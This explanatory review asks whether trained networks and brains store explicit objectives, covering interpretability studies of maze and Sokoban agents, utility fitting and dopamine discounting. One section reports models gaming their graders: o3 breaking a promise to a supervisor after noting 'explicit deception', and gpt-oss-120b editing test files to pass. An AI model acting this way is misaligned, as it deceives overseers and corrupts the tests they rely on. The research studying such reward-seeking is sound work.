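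The post suggests that a language model is like a table whose entries are small computations instead of fixed answers. Each computation is shallow, with few steps in sequence, and a quick process chooses which to run. One computation's output can be another's input. As evidence, the post reports that models facing a hard problem often try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failed attempt to build a better plan. When they misbehave, they seem to seize opportunities rather than follow a larger scheme. If this is right, most of the optimisation may have happened during training, which is the kind of causal history Garrabrant had in mind.

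The post also argues that models have trouble keeping track of a long search because each token (a word or part of a word) passes only about ten bits to the next step. Several replies point out that a model's attention mechanism also lets it read internal results from earlier positions in the text, which carry much more than ten bits. The number of layers limits how far the model can build on those results within one step, but written reasoning allows many more steps.

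Other commenters accept that the parts are shallow but deny that the whole must be. They argue that simple logic gates can make up any program, and that people also rely on rough habits of thought that add up to careful reasoning. This objection seems decisive against concluding that a model has no goal just because its circuits are shallow. The author leans only 55% to 45% towards calling the models agents, and concedes that long chains of written reasoning might make the argument moot.

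*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) holds that a model can do a task if and only if it closely resembles something in the model's training data. This is a claim about performance rather than structure. The theory predicts that rare tasks, such as chess with altered rules, are harder for models than for people, relative to how difficult the tasks are. Testing it requires an independent measure of similarity, since otherwise any success could count as proof that the training data was similar enough. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects that comparing models to lookup tables wrongly suggests that they only memorise, when there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms and representations of the world.

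Even a general algorithm needn't include a goal of the model's own. A user's request usually stays in the text while the model works, so the model can read its current goal there. A model that did this perfectly would pursue thousands of different goals in a day without needing to store any of them in its weights as a top-level objective.

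## What has been found inside trained networks and brains

The theorems about capable agents don't settle whether or where an agent stores its objective, so researchers have looked inside particular agents. In trained networks and animal brains, they have found representations of goal locations and plans, as well as signals that vary with value, and have shown that some of these affect behaviour. Nobody has yet reported finding an explicit representation of the whole discounted objective in either.

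### Decoding a quantity and showing that the system uses it

If a probe can read a quantity from a network's internal activity, the activity carries information about that quantity, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network compares job A, which has a discounted value of 10, with versions of job B that make different payments at the next step, where γ = 0.9. If the network's activity records B's payment, a probe could learn to multiply the payment by 0.9 and output B's discounted value, such as 10.8 for a payment of 12. The network itself might only check whether the payment is above 11.11.

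A researcher can show that a network uses certain activity by changing that activity and seeing whether the network's choice changes. For example, the researcher could replace the activity for a payment of 12 with the activity for a payment of 10 and see whether the network switches to job A. To show that the activity represents discounted value and not just pay, the researcher also has to vary the delay. A signal for discounted value should be the same for a payment of 12 in two steps as for a payment of 10.8 at the next step, because both are worth 9.72 at γ = 0.9.

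### Goals that researchers could move

Early interventions targeted a network's perception. In 2020, *Understanding RL Vision* described edits that made a network blind to particular hazards in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and traps to reach a coin. Each edit mainly increased failures caused by the hazard it hid. This is good evidence that the network used the edited features, because general damage would have increased failures of every kind. But it doesn't show what goal the network was pursuing. Lauro Langosco and colleagues later showed that an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level learns to run right instead of seeking the coin.

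In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that controlled a mouse in a maze containing cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels, each a grid of activity laid out like a map of the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. By editing the activity in these channels, they could often move the mouse's goal and send it to a place they chose.

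That makes the cheese's location a stored part of the objective, much like the destination in a delivery robot's memory. The control was only partial, because the network stored the information in several places and also tended to head for the corner. The location is also only a small part of the objective. The eleven channels don't assign the cheese a reward or specify how much a delay reduces its value.

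### Plans inside Sokoban players

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Sokoban is therefore a good test of whether networks learn to plan without a built-in model of the game or search procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed a network trained this way for concepts that a planner would need. They watched plans form in its activity, then altered those plans, which changed what the network did. During training, the network began to plan at the same time as it began to play better when given extra time to compute. Its method resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

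In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a related network had a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance and affected them. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute, and the researchers showed that training encouraged this.

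Walking in circles delays the reward in exchange for a better plan, as reading the complicated contract did. Suppose only solving the puzzle earns a reward, and γ is 0.99. Four wasted steps reduce the value of a solution by 3.9%, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of solving the puzzle from 90% to more than 93.7%. The network need not make this calculation, because training could have strengthened the habit on levels where it led to more reward.

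*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism. Certain channels each represent one direction, and high activity at a square means a box there will be pushed in that direction. For example, if a box has to move from column 3 to column 6, the channel for "right" should be active at columns 3, 4 and 5. The weights connecting these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and puts negative values at obstacles.

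This is much stronger evidence of a model than a theorem that lets someone calculate a model from an agent's choices, because the researchers located the model and described how the network plans with it. The network stores its plan for the duration of one puzzle, and its weights execute the search. But the goal squares come from the puzzle on the screen, so finding plans doesn't show that the network stores a reward function or a discount factor that it could use if boxes on the left became worth twice as much.

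Signs of planning also appear in less orderly environments. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained networks to explore, remember patches of food and survive in randomly generated arenas. Using methods from neuroscience, they found that the networks stored memories of several features of each patch and showed signs of planning, neither of which could have been detected from the networks' scores alone.

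### A language model in a grid world

In text-maze experiments first published in February 2026, Arghal and colleagues showed how much the information that can be decoded from GPT-OSS-20B's activity can differ from the information that causally affects its behaviour. They recorded the model's activity at a few tokens just before and just after its written reasoning. On 11 by 11 grids, a small neural network trained as a probe identified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. Even on the largest grids, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

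On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many errors come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards a goal on an open grid. About 87% of the model's moves were right in the real maze, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map, so the map lacks some of the information that the model acts on.

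Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Its prediction of the first move was correct 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because maze routes often continue in one direction for several squares.

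Of the quantities that Arghal and colleagues looked for in the model's activity, the distance to the goal is the closest to a value function. The nonlinear probe's average error in estimating this distance fell from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 afterwards. They suggest that reasoning made the model's estimate more accurate, but the same probe explained slightly less of the variation in distance afterwards (36%, down from 40%). The linear probe improved on both measures.

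If reaching the goal is the only reward, a three-step error in the distance would change the discounted value by about 27% at γ = 0.9 but only 3% at γ = 0.99. The distance alone doesn't determine which value the model assigns, or whether it assigns one.

The interventions were less successful. The researchers copied the model's activity from one maze into its processing of another, where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer's activity changed the model's action in none of 456 attempts, but copying every layer at once did change it. In a control test where both mazes called for the same move, the action stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the copying itself did no obvious damage.

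But copying every layer at the tokens that describe the maze is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, so it doesn't isolate a representation of the goal or of distance. The model may spread this information across many layers, so that changing one has little effect, or it may extract the maze from the text again without using the information the probes found.

The prompt did give the model a goal, with instructions to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. But these instructions don't state the discounted objective, since they mention neither probabilities nor a discount factor.

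### Utilities fitted to a model's answers

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. They then tested whether the models valued lotteries at their expected utility. For example, a model that gives one outcome a utility of 10 and another a utility of 4 should give an even chance of each a utility of 7. Larger models came closer to this rule, including when the question described an uncertain situation without giving probabilities.

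More capable models had more similar utilities, and probes could predict these utilities from the models' internal activity. The researchers call these value systems "emergent". They also asked GPT-4o to choose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, and a hyperbolic curve fitted its answers well. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a reward falls quickly at first and more slowly later, whereas a constant discount factor γ reduces it by the same proportion at every step.

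The fitted utilities are ascribed objectives, and they are good ones to the extent that they predict further answers. They don't show that a model uses a utility function, for the same reason that the representation theorems don't. A model might instead reproduce opinions that are common in its training text, which would also explain why models trained on similar text agree. The probes show that the network's activity carries information about its answers, but any network that is about to choose one outcome over another must carry some information of this kind, whether or not it uses a utility function.

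Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that language models' expressed cultural preferences changed a great deal with the format of the question. Forcing a model to choose can also produce a ranking between outcomes to which it would otherwise be indifferent. A stronger test would be to change the internal activity that predicts a utility and check whether the model then makes different choices in real tasks as well as in surveys.

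### Whether seeking reward requires a representation of reward

An agent can earn a lot of reward without representing it, as a Q-table does once its entries are right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models. It calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that the model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition requires a representation of the grader, and it takes experiments to find out whether training produces one.

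A model with the goal of pleasing its grader and a model with the goal of helping its users act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work, so ordinary behaviour can't show which goal a model has. Højmark and colleagues separated the two goals by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only the preferences, never how an AI responded to them, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

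The contrast between two authorities was necessary because, in early trials, a model that learned only the grader's preference often attributed it to everyone else too. The model might therefore have followed the preference to please users.

The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. When the grader and the users disagreed about one feature of short programs, reversing their preferences changed the grader-pleasing model's style by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. The method usually identified the right authority. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. The researchers attribute this to having trained it from a model that already favoured graders.

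They then tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of a training run that built up its capabilities without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew on average during training, while conflicts between other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

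| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership, so a late model that followed its developers would have broken the promise less often in the first condition than in the second.

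The method also measured a larger shift towards the grader's preference in models that had learned to cheat. One version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short programs, its average shift was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's shift from 2 points to 15.

These are interventions, so they show that beliefs about the grader affect what the models do. The late o3 model therefore seems to store a description of what earns reward, although the method doesn't show where in the network. Retraining on documents might also have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the results, since the documents contained no examples of behaviour and the method recovered known differences between models, but they didn't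 compare the models broadly before and after retraining.

More direct evidence comes from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's probes showed that the model internally distinguished training environments that were easy to cheat from those that were harder. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This intervention suggests that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

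None of these findings shows that a model represents the discounted objective. Each coding test measures whose preference the model follows in its current task, so the results are consistent with any discount factor γ. The tests also don't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means, for example to avoid being changed. Only the first would have reward as its top-level objective.

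The word "reward" can also refer to different quantities. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that seeks the most reward in the current training episode from one that seeks the return on a particular action, meaning the credit that training gives that action. Suppose training discounts by γ = 0.9 when it assigns credit, and a model can earn 10 now or 12 three steps later in the same episode. A model that seeks the most reward in the episode waits for the 12, while one that seeks return takes the 10, because the delayed reward adds only 12 × 0.9³ ≈ 8.75 to the action's credit. Neither motive alone gives a model a reason to care about what happens after the episode.

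The main result may not apply to every model. The LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Højmark and colleagues had warned that their evidence of growth came from a single training run, and that a negative result in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked. The failed replication is therefore weak evidence about o3, but a good reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward.

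Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during training, and tests it on several models and training methods. The account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough.

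A rough calculation shows why the variety of training environments might matter. Suppose a habit that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times stronger than a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose also that each training run adds 1% to the strength of any strategy that would have earned reward in that run. After 1,000 runs in one environment, both have grown equally and the habit is still 1,000 times stronger. If the runs are divided equally among ten environments, with a different habit for each, every habit grows for only 100 runs, while the general strategy grows for all 1,000 and ends up nearly eight times stronger than any of the habits. Real strategies compete in more complicated ways, and reasoning about a grader might take longer or fail more often than following a habit.

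### What a model writes about its goals

The late o3 model often wrote about graders in its reasoning. In one example the researchers selected, it wrote that it was about to commit "explicit deception", then broke its promise, giving as its reason that the grader would check whether the tests passed. This reason is consistent with the experiment, but the reasons a model writes are not always reliable.

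Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3 for reward-seeking. The models mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so some of those actions must have occurred without any written mention of a grader. In training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

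A model's written reasoning can also give a motive opposite to the one its choice suggests. When researchers put the conflict between graders and users into the prompt, one model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Its choice alone would have suggested loyalty to users. OpenAI reports that reasoning late in training was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation, or even in training.

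A written goal can still drive behaviour, because a language model's earlier text is part of its input. Suppose a model choosing between jobs A and B writes that it discounts by γ = 0.9, and then chooses B. To test whether the statement affects the choice, an experimenter could change the number to 0.95, which makes A the better choice, and let the model continue. If the model then chose A, and also chose correctly for other values of γ and other jobs, the statement would be part of what causes its choices. If it still chose B, the statement would describe the choice without causing it.

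### Neurons that follow value

In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. The monkeys' choices showed how much of one juice they would trade for the other. Some neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, and others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. If a monkey treated one drop of grape juice as worth three drops of apple juice, a neuron of the second kind would respond about equally when the monkey chose either amount. These neurons' responses didn't depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey had to look.

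Such a neuron seems to put different goods on a single scale, as a utility function does. But an experiment that varied both the size of a reward and the wait for it gave a different result. In *Encoding of Time-Discounted Rewards in Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Independent of Value Representation* (Roesch, Taylor and Schoenbaum, 2006), most of the neurons recorded in rats responded more strongly to rewards that came after a short delay, but these neurons didn't respond to changes in size. A signal for discounted value should respond to both, so that a larger reward can make up for a longer wait.

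Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* that the brain doesn't, by default, represent value on a common scale and use it to choose. Consistent choices don't imply that anything in the brain stores values. People and animals could often choose by simple rules, or learn directly which action to take, as an agent trained by policy gradients does. Brain activity that rises with value might instead reflect attention, since a better juice is likely to attract more of it.

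The best reply is an experiment that changes the activity. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) applied electric currents to the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. A weak current during an offer raised the value the monkey put on it and biased the choice predictably. A strong current made choices more erratic. This shows that the region contributes to choices, and predictable biases are hard to explain as mere damage. The experiment is less decisive against Hayden and Niv, because stimulating a circuit that directly favours one option could also bias choices. Even if the neurons do hold values, those values are a stored part, like the entries in a Q-table.

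### More than one discount factor

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Researchers usually model this response as the kind of error used to update a Q-table, with one γ for the whole brain. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested the assumption of a single γ by recording from dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks. Individual neurons responded as if they discounted at different rates. A neuron with a high γ in one task tended to have a high γ in the other, which suggests that the discount rate is a property of the neuron rather than the task.

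A range of discount factors preserves information about a reward's size and timing that a single discounted value loses. If a reward of 12 will arrive in two steps, a neuron with γ = 0.9 encodes its value as 9.72, and one with γ = 0.5 encodes it as 3. A reward of 10.8 at the next step would also produce 9.72 in the first neuron. The ratio of the two values is 3.24, or (0.9/0.5)², so another circuit could compute from the pair that the delay is two steps and the reward is 12.

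Combining the neurons can also produce choices that no constant γ would. If an animal averages these two neurons' values, it prefers 10 now to 12 at the next step, because the second offer is worth only 8.4. If both offers are delayed by ten steps, they are worth about 1.75 and 1.89, so it prefers the 12. An agent with one constant γ would never reverse its preference this way, because the delay would multiply both values by the same factor. Masset and colleagues suggest that such a mixture could help explain why people and animals often don't discount at a constant rate.

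The evidence for different discount rates comes from recordings, which can't show how the rest of the brain uses those rates. Researchers fit a neuron's γ to its responses. The cell may discount through its own properties and connections, without storing a number that anything else could read.

An animal's choices are an even less direct guide. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the "hot stove effect", in which an animal or a person neglects an option after one early bad experience with it. A mouse that avoids delayed rewards may therefore have been unlucky the first time it waited. Fitting a single discount factor γ to its choices would give a low value, even if most of its dopamine neurons discounted very little.
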